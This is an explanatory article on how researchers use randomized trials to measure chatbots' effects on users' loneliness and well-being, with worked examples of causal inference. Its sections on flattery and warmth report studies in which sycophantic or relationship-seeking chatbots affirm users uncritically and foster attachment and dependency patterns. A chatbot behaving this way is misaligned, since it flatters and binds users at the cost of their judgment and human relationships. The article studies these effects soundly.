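# Ethical randomized trials of how chatbots affect their users

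## Why does it take a randomized trial to know what chatbots do to users?

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations, and most now use large language models. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general assistants. Others, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer company or role-play, and many of their users call the chatbot a friend or partner. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and researchers disagree about whether this helps or harms their mental health and relationships. To find out, some researchers run randomized trials. They randomly assign people to different conditions, such as a month with or without a chatbot, so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to those conditions.

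Without a randomized trial, researchers can compare people who already use chatbots a lot with people who don't. Heavy users are often lonelier. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported that among 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, those who spent more time on it were lonelier at the end and socialized less. Chatbots may cause loneliness, perhaps by taking up time people would have spent with friends. But lonely people may also seek out chatbots (reverse causation), or something else, such as a breakup or a move to a strange city, may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use (confounding). All three explanations can be true at once, even for one person, but they have different practical implications. If chatbots cause loneliness, lonely people should use them less. If loneliness merely drives people to chatbots,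 taking the chatbot away removes a comfort without making them less lonely.

The correlation between chatbot use and well-being varies across studies and kinds of use. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that among 1,131 American users of Character.AI, intensive use was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. People with smaller social networks were also more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, as one would expect if isolation precedes chatbot use.

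### What researchers can learn by watching users

In the broadest study of ordinary use, conducted inside OpenAI, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Each classifier is a prompt that asks a language model a short question, such as whether the assistant has called the user by a pet name. No human read the conversations. The team focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, meaning anyone who on at least one day ranked among the top 1,000 by messages sent, and compared them with a random sample of other voice users. The two groups also gave 4,076 responses to a voluntary pop-up survey.

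Emotional talk was rare and very unevenly spread. Of the roughly 6,000 heavy users the team studied most closely, most rarely set off most of the classifiers. The classifiers fired regularly for the top tenth, and for a few people they fired in more than half of all conversations. Over time most users' scores stayed flat or fell, but a small group's rose. That group is the one to worry about, but Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model's behaviour or events in their lives had drawn these people in, because OpenAI knew too little about them and had not recorded even their gender.

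Surveying the same people again later should help identify causes, since a cause has to come before its effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so at the end. More intensive use at the end was associated with less time spent with other people in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.17), which was in turn associated with lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as displacement, meaning that chatbot use replaces time with other people and so lowers well-being.

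The year between the surveys supports this argument less than it seems to, because later use, time with people and later well-being were all measured in the second survey. Someone who became depressed during the year, withdrew from friends and turned to Character.AI would give the same answers. Engagement at the start, which was measured a year earlier, had no significant direct link to later well-being once the researchers had adjusted for engagement at the end. Many participants also dropped out. Some 62.9 percent never returned, largely because they had left the website that the team used for recruitment, and those who did return had started out with lower well-being and less intensive use. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences statistically, but they acknowledge that no correction can account for factors they did not measure. The link between intensive use and lower well-being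 also conflicts with the 2025 survey, in which intensive use went with higher well-being.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, came closer to separating the effect of loneliness on chatbot use from the effect of chatbot use on loneliness. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, at four-month intervals. Hedrih (2026) reported in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 979 people answered every time and that 26 to 30 percent of respondents in each round had used a chatbot for social purposes. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after the increase.

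The evidence supports both explanations, but only on one measure, a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader scale of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted lower connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that the broader scale captures a stable self-image, which a few months of chatting would hardly shift. That is plausible, but the explanation came after the result. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk said the effects were small and about equal in both directions. He warned against calling them a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could drive both chatbot use and isolation. He and Dunn had asked about breakups, relocations and new children, but a questionnaire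 can't cover everything that makes a person lonely.

Statistical matching is a more elaborate attempt to solve the same problem. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched 1,984 Reddit users who wrote about their Replika with users who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. They matched users on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress, then compared the year before the first Replika post with the year after. Language expressing loneliness and suicidal thoughts rose more among the Replika users than in any comparison group. Comparing changes removes stable differences between people, but not the effect of a bereavement in the same month as the first conversation with Replika, and people may well take up a companion chatbot because of a bereavement. Yuan and colleagues used matching because they considered randomization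 "neither practical nor ethical" for these products. Several teams have shown, before or since, that it is practical, though whether it is ethical depends on how they do it.

### Potential outcomes and the average treatment effect

What one would like to know about a chatbot user is how lonely she would be had she never opened the app. Write Y(1) for her loneliness a month from now if she uses a chatbot and Y(0) for her loneliness if she does not. These are her potential outcomes, and the chatbot's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Since she either uses it or doesn't, one of the two numbers always stays hidden, and her individual effect with it. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, therefore turn to the average over a population. The average treatment effect is

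E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean over everyone in the population. It is the mean difference in loneliness if everyone used the chatbot instead of nobody.

Comparing users with non-users can badly misestimate a chatbot's effect, as the table of six invented people shows. It lists both potential outcomes for each person, meaning their loneliness on a scale from 0 to 10 with the chatbot and without it. A real researcher can only ever observe one of the two for each person.

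| Person | Y(0), without chatbot | Y(1), with chatbot | Effect | Uses a chatbot? | Observed loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 7 | −2 | yes | 7 |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | −2 | yes | 6 |
| Chloe | 7 | 8 | +1 | yes | 8 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | −1 | no | 4 |
| Ema | 3 | 2 | −1 | no | 3 |
| Finn | 2 | 1 | −1 | no | 2 |

The effects add up to −6, so the average treatment effect is −1, meaning the chatbot makes these people less lonely on average. A researcher who sees only the last two columns finds a mean of 7 among users and 3 among non-users, and concludes that chatbots add 4 points of loneliness when they actually remove 1. The teaching slides *Potential Outcomes and Causal Inference* split such a difference into the treatment effect plus selection bias, the gap that would have separated the groups with no treatment. Without a chatbot, the users would have averaged 8 and the non-users 3, so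 the selection bias is 5, and −1 + 5 = 4. (The split is exact here because users and non-users have the same average effect.) Hernán and Robins describe the same problem in medicine, where aspirin could halve deaths and still appear to increase them if doctors mostly prescribe it to patients at high risk of dying.

Now let a lottery decide who gets the chatbot. Write A = 1 for people who draw it and A = 0 for the rest, and suppose that everyone does as assigned. Then

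E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

A researcher can observe everything on the left-hand side. The first step holds because we observe Y(1) for people who got the chatbot and Y(0) for the others. The second holds because the lottery assigns people regardless of how lonely they are or would become, so each group represents the whole population. The last holds because a difference of means equals the mean of the differences.

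Random assignment gives the right answer on average, but not every time. There are 20 ways to draw three of these six people. The resulting differences between the groups range from −6 to +4 and average exactly −1, but 8 of the 20 are positive. With thousands of participants, these chance errors become small, which is one reason the size of a trial matters so much.

Even a very large trial has two limits. First, an average can hide people like Chloe, whom the chatbot made lonelier. Hernán and Robins give an example of 20 patients in which a treatment kills six and saves six, so its average effect is zero. Emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small minority of users, so an average near zero would be weak reassurance about them. Second, the derivation assumes that everyone in a group gets the same treatment, which fails if a company updates its model halfway through the trial. It also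 assumes that one person's assignment doesn't affect other people's outcomes, which fails if a participant's friends are in the trial too and start seeing less of her.

### Who can randomize what

404 Media reported that researchers at the University of British Columbia divided 300 first-semester students into three groups, or arms: daily texting with a fellow student, daily messages to a chatbot, and a short daily writing task. The writing arm can serve as the control group, which is used to estimate what would happen without the thing being tested. The choice of control affects what a trial finds, because a chatbot may help more than a writing task but less than a person.

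Researchers also measure loneliness on different scales, so they often report a standardized effect size, d. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a difference of −1 point gives d = −0.5.

Universities run most of the published trials. Their sizes range from 183 participants, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), to 12,365 French adults. In the larger trial, three economists had half of the adults hold personal conversations with chatbots for four weeks, as *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* reported (Osmonbekov, 2026). University researchers normally submit their plans to an ethics board, which reviews research on people before it starts and is called an institutional review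 board (IRB) in the United States. They also obtain informed consent, which means that participants agree voluntarily, knowing what the study involves and what its risks are. They can randomize whether people use a chatbot, what they talk about and, within limits, how the chatbot behaves, but they cannot change the product that millions of others are using.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are in much the same position. If they run an openly available model on their own machines, they can also change its character directly, for instance by making it warmer.

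Companies can change the product itself, and they constantly do so in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions, usually without asking them. These tests suit questions about clicks and return visits but are a poor fit for well-being. Phang and colleagues explain that OpenAI lacks background information about its users, that few of them fill in surveys, and that it cannot require people on the ordinary platform to use voice or discuss personal matters. They also believe that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, particularly one that looks for harm. OpenAI therefore joined the MIT Media Lab in a separate trial with recruited volunteers, specially created accounts, IRB approval and explicit consent.

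Researchers can't randomize everything that matters. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation, and detected no significant effects of these assignments. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but could continue for as long as they liked, so the trial's finding that longer use went with more loneliness is a correlation. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* includes the same caveat. Researchers also can't randomize years of attachment to a companion chatbot, because no ethics board would let them induce it in lonely people to see what happens.

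The companies, then, have users and data that independent researchers lack. For their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues relied on participants to donate their chat histories, and 237 of 1,131 did. In the follow-up, they could not find out whether Character.AI had changed its models during the study. Phang and colleagues had access to millions of conversations, but the lead authors worked for OpenAI, whose product they were evaluating. They published their classifier prompts, so anyone can repeat the method, but only OpenAI can repeat it on ChatGPT's users.

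## What have trials learned by changing how a chatbot behaves?

Some trials give every participant a chatbot and randomly assign how it behaves. One group might get a warm chatbot and another a cold one. If the two versions are otherwise the same, a later difference between the groups comes from the warmth. Developers have to decide how warm, flattering or forgetful their products are, and they can learn from these trials how such decisions affect users.

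It cannot tell anyone whether using a chatbot is good or bad in the first place. If Y(warm), Y(cold) and Y(none) are a person's potential outcomes for loneliness with each version and with no chatbot, then

Y(warm) − Y(cold) = [Y(warm) − Y(none)] − [Y(cold) − Y(none)]

The trial estimates the average of the left-hand side. If the estimate is zero, the data would look the same whether neither chatbot had any effect, both made people two points lonelier, or both made them two points less lonely.

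### Voice, topic and the trouble with adjusting for usage

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT by text, through a neutral voice or through an engaging voice, and had open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Crossing the three versions with the three kinds of conversation, in a 3×3 factorial design, gives nine groups of about 109 people. Researchers can pool the kinds of conversation to compare the three versions, with about 327 people in each, and use the same participants to compare the kinds of conversation.

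The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though less so among heavy users, and that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier. These comparisons adjusted for how long each participant used ChatGPT per day. The revised abstract reports no significant effect from any of the assigned conditions.

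Adjusting for usage, which is meant to account for differences between heavy and light users, can create a difference between groups where none exists if the assignment influenced usage. It may well have done so, since average use in the March 2025 version ranged from 4.35 to 6.16 minutes a day between groups.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 people to a text chatbot and 100 to a voice chatbot. Each group has 50 lonely people, who score 8 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 10, and 50 people who aren't lonely, who score 2. Neither chatbot changes anyone's loneliness. Lonely people tend to talk for longer, so in the text group, 40 of the 50 lonely people and 10 of the 50 others become heavy users. Voice is more fun, so in that group all 50 lonely people and 25 of the others become heavy users.

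| | Text: people | Text: mean loneliness | Voice: people | Voice: mean loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 50 | 3.2 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Heavy users | 50 | 6.8 | 75 | 6.0 |
| Everyone | 100 | 5.0 | 100 | 5.0 |

The bottom row correctly shows that voice makes no difference to loneliness. Yet the voice group looks less lonely among both light and heavy users, so an analyst who adjusts for usage would wrongly conclude that voice reduces loneliness by about a point. This happens because voice turned 25 light users into heavy ones. Their average loneliness is 4.4, which is high for a light user and low for a heavy one, so moving them from the light row to the heavy row lowers both averages.

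Adjustment can also hide a real effect. If an engaging voice makes people lonelier by keeping them on the app longer, holding time on the app constant removes that harm from the estimate. Adjusting for loneliness measured before random assignment carries neither risk, because the assignment cannot have changed it, and it usually makes the estimate more precise.

Fang and colleagues do not explain the change in their revised abstract, and this bias may not be the cause. But the bias does make the effects reported in the first version weak evidence about voices and topics.

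The revised result also doesn't show that voice and topic are harmless. According to Fang and colleagues, both the participants and ChatGPT behaved differently across the conditions, so the assignments did change the conversations. But Phang and colleagues, reporting on the same trial, say that 28 days may be too short for well-being to shift. They also expect that people assigned subjects that didn't interest them, perhaps in a voice they wouldn't have picked, engaged less emotionally than they would have by choice. If they ran the trial again, they would like to include people who used no chatbot.

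### Warmth in measured doses

Researchers usually change a chatbot's manner by writing instructions into its prompt. The strength of such instructions is hard to adjust in small steps, and a participant can undo them by asking for something else. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the model's internal computations instead. The team, from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied relationship-seeking chatbots, which act like a friend by showing warmth, claiming to have feelings and inviting closeness.

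A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one of these layers. To find the right one, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and the others less probable, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model itself, Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, stayed as it was. If h stands for the activations at the chosen layer and v for the vector, the steered model continues its computation with

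h + λv

where λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the researchers add the whole vector, at −1 they subtract it, and at 0 they leave the model alone. The trial used these three doses and the two halfway between them, −0.5 and +0.5.

A participant's later requests can compete with an instruction in the prompt, because both are text. The steering vector is applied to the model's computation regardless of what the conversation contains. Kirk and colleagues tested this with simulated users who asked, midway through a conversation, for a close friend or for something more like a tool. Prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. A trial needs this stability, because the arms differ less if participants talk a cold chatbot into being warm. However, the test used doses of ±1.5, which are stronger than any in the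 trial. At a dose of 0, there is no steering to keep the behaviour stable, so the main analysis compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In the team's tests, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 37 percent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

For the month-long trial, the team recruited 2,028 British adults whose mix of ages, genders and races matched the census. They talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned them to discuss emotional matters or debate government policy, and to use a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. The table gives the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots. Points are on scales from 0 to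 100, and SD stands for standard deviation.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
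| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Kirk and colleagues call the sadness "separation distress" and treat it as their main measure of attachment. Six points out of 100 is a modest difference, and people can be a little sad when anything pleasant ends. Participants could also choose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and those with relationship-seeking versions were, on average, no more likely to do so.

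The results on health are more solid than the lack of a significant effect in the MIT and OpenAI trial, because Kirk and colleagues report how large a difference would be consistent with their data. The 95 percent confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. If a chatbot that befriended users had made them noticeably happier or unhappier over a month than one that kept its distance, this trial would probably have detected the difference.

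Engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, +0.5, and were lower at +1. A trial with only the two extreme doses would have missed the peak and understated the effects of a moderately warm chatbot. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine expresses too much feeling or claims a life it hasn't had. They also had GPT-4.1 grade the replies of 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025, and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28, closer to the peak than to zero. This comparison is rough, because it relies on an automated grader and single replies, but it suggests that ordinary assistants already have much of the warmth that produced the most attachment in the trial.

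Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research. For each participant, they estimated the trends in how likeable and engaging the chatbot seemed and in separation distress. They counted falling liking combined with rising distress as a sign of dependency, and found it in 23 percent of participants. The share was about 4 percentage points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots than with relationship-avoiding ones. This gives a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who got the relationship-seeking kind. The number was 11 when comparing people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot to people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

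The classification behind these numbers uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose distress rose by a fraction of a point counts as much as one who became miserable. Average liking also fell for relationship-seeking chatbots, where it had started higher, and rose for the others. That alone would push more people in the first group into the pattern, even if nobody became dependent. The statistical test was one-sided, so it tested only for an increase (p = 0.025). Longer trials should look for this pattern, but multiplying one in 23 by the number of chatbot users would not give a count of addicts.

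Another 1,506 people had a single session with one of the same chatbots and answered a follow-up survey about a month later, bringing the total to 3,534. They were randomly assigned to a chatbot, but participants were not randomly assigned to the single-session or month-long study. Although both groups came from the same recruitment pool, people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session.

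In the month-long trial, people who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). That comparison is sound because the topics were randomly assigned. To find out whether emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the single-session participants. The policy group was doing better than those participants, and the emotional group about the same, so the researchers suggest that emotional conversations deprived people of a benefit they could have had elsewhere. That may be right, but it relies on the comparison with single-session participants, which was not randomized.

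### Flattery and other people

The warmer versions of Llama were also more sycophantic, so some of their appeal may have come from agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, varied agreement while keeping the instructions on tone and style the same. Their sycophantic chatbot actively affirmed the user's views and reasoning, which is how they define sycophancy. A challenging chatbot offered counterarguments, and a neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides. All three ran on the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because language models tend to flatter by default, the neutral chatbot needed a second pass through the model to remove validating phrases from each of its replies. The neutral chatbot is the right comparison for a study of flattery, because a difference between the sycophantic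 and challenging chatbots could come from the challenge.

In the longest of their studies, which ran for 12 sessions over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal problems with one of the three versions or had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which bad advice could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), though they spent as much time with others. Their preference for asking friends and family for personal advice over asking the chatbot was also 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's (d = 0.19).

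The shift in advice-seeking was one of four primary outcomes, which Ibrahim and colleagues had named in advance as their main tests. The other three showed no significant difference: how well participants felt other people understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. Satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory outcome, which the team had also registered in advance but not as a main test. A difference of a fifth of a point on an exploratory measure should be replicated before anyone bases policy on it. The topics may also have exaggerated the difference, because flattery could do more harm there than in response to a request for a recipe.

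Ibrahim and colleagues argue that flattery from a chatbot makes conversations with friends less satisfying because it raises the standard by which people judge each other. Participants in the neutral group felt that other people understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. Once the researchers adjusted for the gap, the effect on social satisfaction was no longer significant. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that it would take more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand the same problem (d = 0.18).

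The adjustment raises the same problem as the invented voice trial. The chatbots were assigned at random, but how understood people felt afterwards was not. A participant who quarrelled with her sister during those three weeks might feel both less understood and less satisfied. The explanation is plausible, and the experiment on expected effort supports it, but the adjusted analysis can't establish it. Ibrahim and colleagues did test one rival explanation, that sycophantic chatbots turn people against whoever they are complaining about. In a further study of 1,099 people, one conversation did not make them blame the other person more, though three weeks of conversations might.

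The trial included people without a chatbot, but the differences above are all between sycophantic and neutral chatbots. They measure only the effect of adding flattery, and a neutral chatbot may also affect its users.

### Chatbots that remember

In a month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found little sign that remembering earlier conversations made a chatbot harder to leave. Participants noticed the memory. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, they averaged 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. They also saw the chatbot with memory as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points. But memory did not make the chatbot more engaging or change participants' emotional or social health.

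*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial by researchers at Google DeepMind, focused on personalisation. It had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Everyone first filled in a long questionnaire about their life, habits and personality. For a third of them, the chatbot started with no information about them. For another third, it received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the rest, it received a portrait drawn from the questionnaire. The difference between the two personalised versions matters for products, since one builds up information about the user gradually, as a person would, while the other has it from the start.

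Participants felt closer to the chatbot with every session, but those with a personalised chatbot felt no closer to it than those whose chatbot knew nothing about them. Personalisation also had no significant effect on how deep people thought their conversations were, how much they regretted sharing, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from the chatbot in a test of over-reliance. The trial could have missed small effects, because Akbulut and colleagues planned it to detect differences of d = 0.30 with 380 people per arm and ended up with about 330. The effects of flattery on social satisfaction and advice-seeking were only about 0.2.

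The researchers counted disclosures in the chat logs and found that they increased faster with the chatbot that remembered, even though participants did not describe these conversations as more intimate. If that holds up, people may reveal more than they realize. The average difference over the week was small (3.34 disclosures against 3.04) and just missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.052).

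After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the questionnaire). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can feel presumptuous if it seems to know you before you have met. But the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember in the first session. The researchers note that it had only received the same instructions on how to personalise as the questionnaire group's chatbot, and that these instructions may account for the difference. Any trial of personalisation also tests the wording of the instructions used to produce it.

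The result closest to flattery's effect on social life was a change in how comfortable participants felt asking other people for personal advice. Over the five days, comfort with asking friends, acquaintances and experts fell in the control and memory groups. In the questionnaire group, it held steady for friends and experts, and the difference from the control group was significant for experts (d = 0.29) but not quite for friends (d = 0.25). Akbulut and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that a chatbot that recites a file may seem too unlike a person for anyone to take it for a substitute, but the trial did not test this.

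Randomization supports a causal reading of the difference between these groups, but not of the fall itself, which was measured by comparing the same people before and after, with no group that went without a chatbot. Five days of thinking hard about their relationships might make anyone warier of asking a friend for advice. The growing closeness, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute to repeated exposure, also lacks this comparison group. They included only people who completed all five sessions, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out.

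### Why early ratings mislead

In all four trials, the chatbot's behavior had little or no detectable effect on how users were doing after a few days or weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between their sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. Warmth and flattery had much clearer effects on what users thought of the chatbot. People found the warm one engaging and the flattering one understanding, and they became more willing to turn to a chatbot again. So a company that measures only whether users like a new version learns almost nothing about whether it is good for them.

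People's first impressions of a chatbot may not even show whether they will go on liking it. In the first session of the month-long British trial, participants rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots had fallen and ratings of the others had risen at about the same rate. Relationship-seeking chatbots also lifted people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the others did, but that lift shrank over the month. As Kirk and colleagues point out, developers typically train models on preferences that people express after a single interaction, which is when a relationship-seeking chatbot has its greatest advantage.

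Letting users choose does not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three of their chatbots, without labels, for three turns each. Afterward, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Those who picked it mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

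Four weeks is still short, and the trials found opposite trends in how understood people felt by their chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this feeling grew slightly over three weeks, especially with the sycophantic chatbot. In the British trial it declined every week, and faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. The two teams used different models, and half of the British participants were arguing about policy, which may explain the difference. If a trial ends after five days, with closeness still rising, its results can't show whether closeness would have kept rising or started to fall.

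The samples also contain few of the people who cause the most concern. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery did not have stronger effects on people with weaker social ties, which is mildly reassuring. But of the 2,028 people who entered the month-long British trial, only 4 percent, or about 80, had been using AI every day for company or emotional support. That leaves about 16 for each level of warmth.

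## What have trials learned by giving people a chatbot or taking it away?

To learn whether using a chatbot is good or bad for people, researchers need a comparison group that goes without one. They can give a chatbot to some people who don't use one, or take it away from some people who do.

Trials that give people a chatbot and trials that take one away can produce different answers, and both can be right. If a man who has spent two years asking ChatGPT about things he used to ask his brother loses it for a fortnight, he may start ringing his brother again and feel less lonely. A newcomer told to chat with a bot for ten minutes a day still rings his brother, so the chatbot may not change his loneliness. Unlike newcomers, established users also chose the product, presumably because it gives them something. And a fortnight without a chatbot differs from never having had one, since people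 may miss it, or enjoy the break because they know it will end.

### Three weeks of Replika

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. The games were a sensible control because they also involve typing words alone on an app that rewards people for coming back. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of every session, and Guingrich checked them all. Both groups did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

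Over the three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (measured by a questionnaire about friendships, belonging and similar matters) or in how helpful they thought the daily task was for their relationships. The Replika group wanted company and support more than the other group after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not at the end. Among those who answered a follow-up survey a month later, 22 percent of the Replika group were still using Replika, while 62 percent of the other group were still playing the games. The participants had not sought out a companion chatbot and evidently found it easier to give up than the games, but this may not apply to people who download one because they are lonely.

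The trial could easily have missed a modest effect. With 155 people completing it, about 78 in each group, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. A much larger trial found effects of flattery on people's social lives that were less than half that size.

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on the finding that people who saw more of a human mind in Replika also reported that it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. But nobody randomized how human Replika seemed, and some people may give stronger answers to every question. That could explain why the word-game group showed a weaker version of the same correlation (0.33), even though a crossword has no mind.

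The University of British Columbia trial, which compared a chatbot with a fellow student and a journal-writing task, also found no lasting benefit from the chatbot. Only the students who texted another person for two weeks became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot, which the researchers had designed to be as supportive as possible, reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day did.

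Yet people do feel less lonely just after talking to a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) asked people how lonely they felt before and after each daily chat for a week. Loneliness fell by an estimated 7.6 points after a chat, from an average of 36.6, and the drop shrank over the week. These results are compatible with the Canadian ones if the relief wears off before the next day. De Freitas and colleagues also suggest that participants may have experienced the study's daily check-ins as caring, in which case some improvement over the week would come from taking part in research.

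### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a deactivation trial, which pays current users to stop using a product for a set time. Economists had earlier run such trials with Facebook. The Stanford-led team randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Eighty-four percent named productivity as their most frequent use, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

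The control group gave up AI for a day so that both groups would have a similar experience of the study. The researchers hoped this would make controls less likely to quit and reduce demand effects, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want. They also sorted participants by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT, then randomized within each category so that the two groups would match on both.

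The team enforced the ban with a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI services. Participants could still open ChatGPT on a phone, so the extension also checked the list of recent conversations on each person's ChatGPT account, which covers all devices. This check couldn't detect phone conversations with other assistants, so the team relied on participants to report those. Among people who completed the final survey, 81 percent of the 14-day group and 92 percent of the one-day group complied fully.

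Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). A change of that size would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The 14-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, broader psychological well-being or time spent working. In a follow-up survey two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02).

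Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces human company even when people use it for practical tasks. Someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT misses the conversation they would have had by asking a relative. In written answers, 7.7 percent of the 14-day group said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42 percent noticed little or no change in their social lives. Loneliness also fell further among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, though not among those who used it for more hours a day. That fits the idea that people lose the habit of asking each other over years, an effect that a trial with new users would miss. But nobody randomized account age, and early adopters differ from late ones in many ways.

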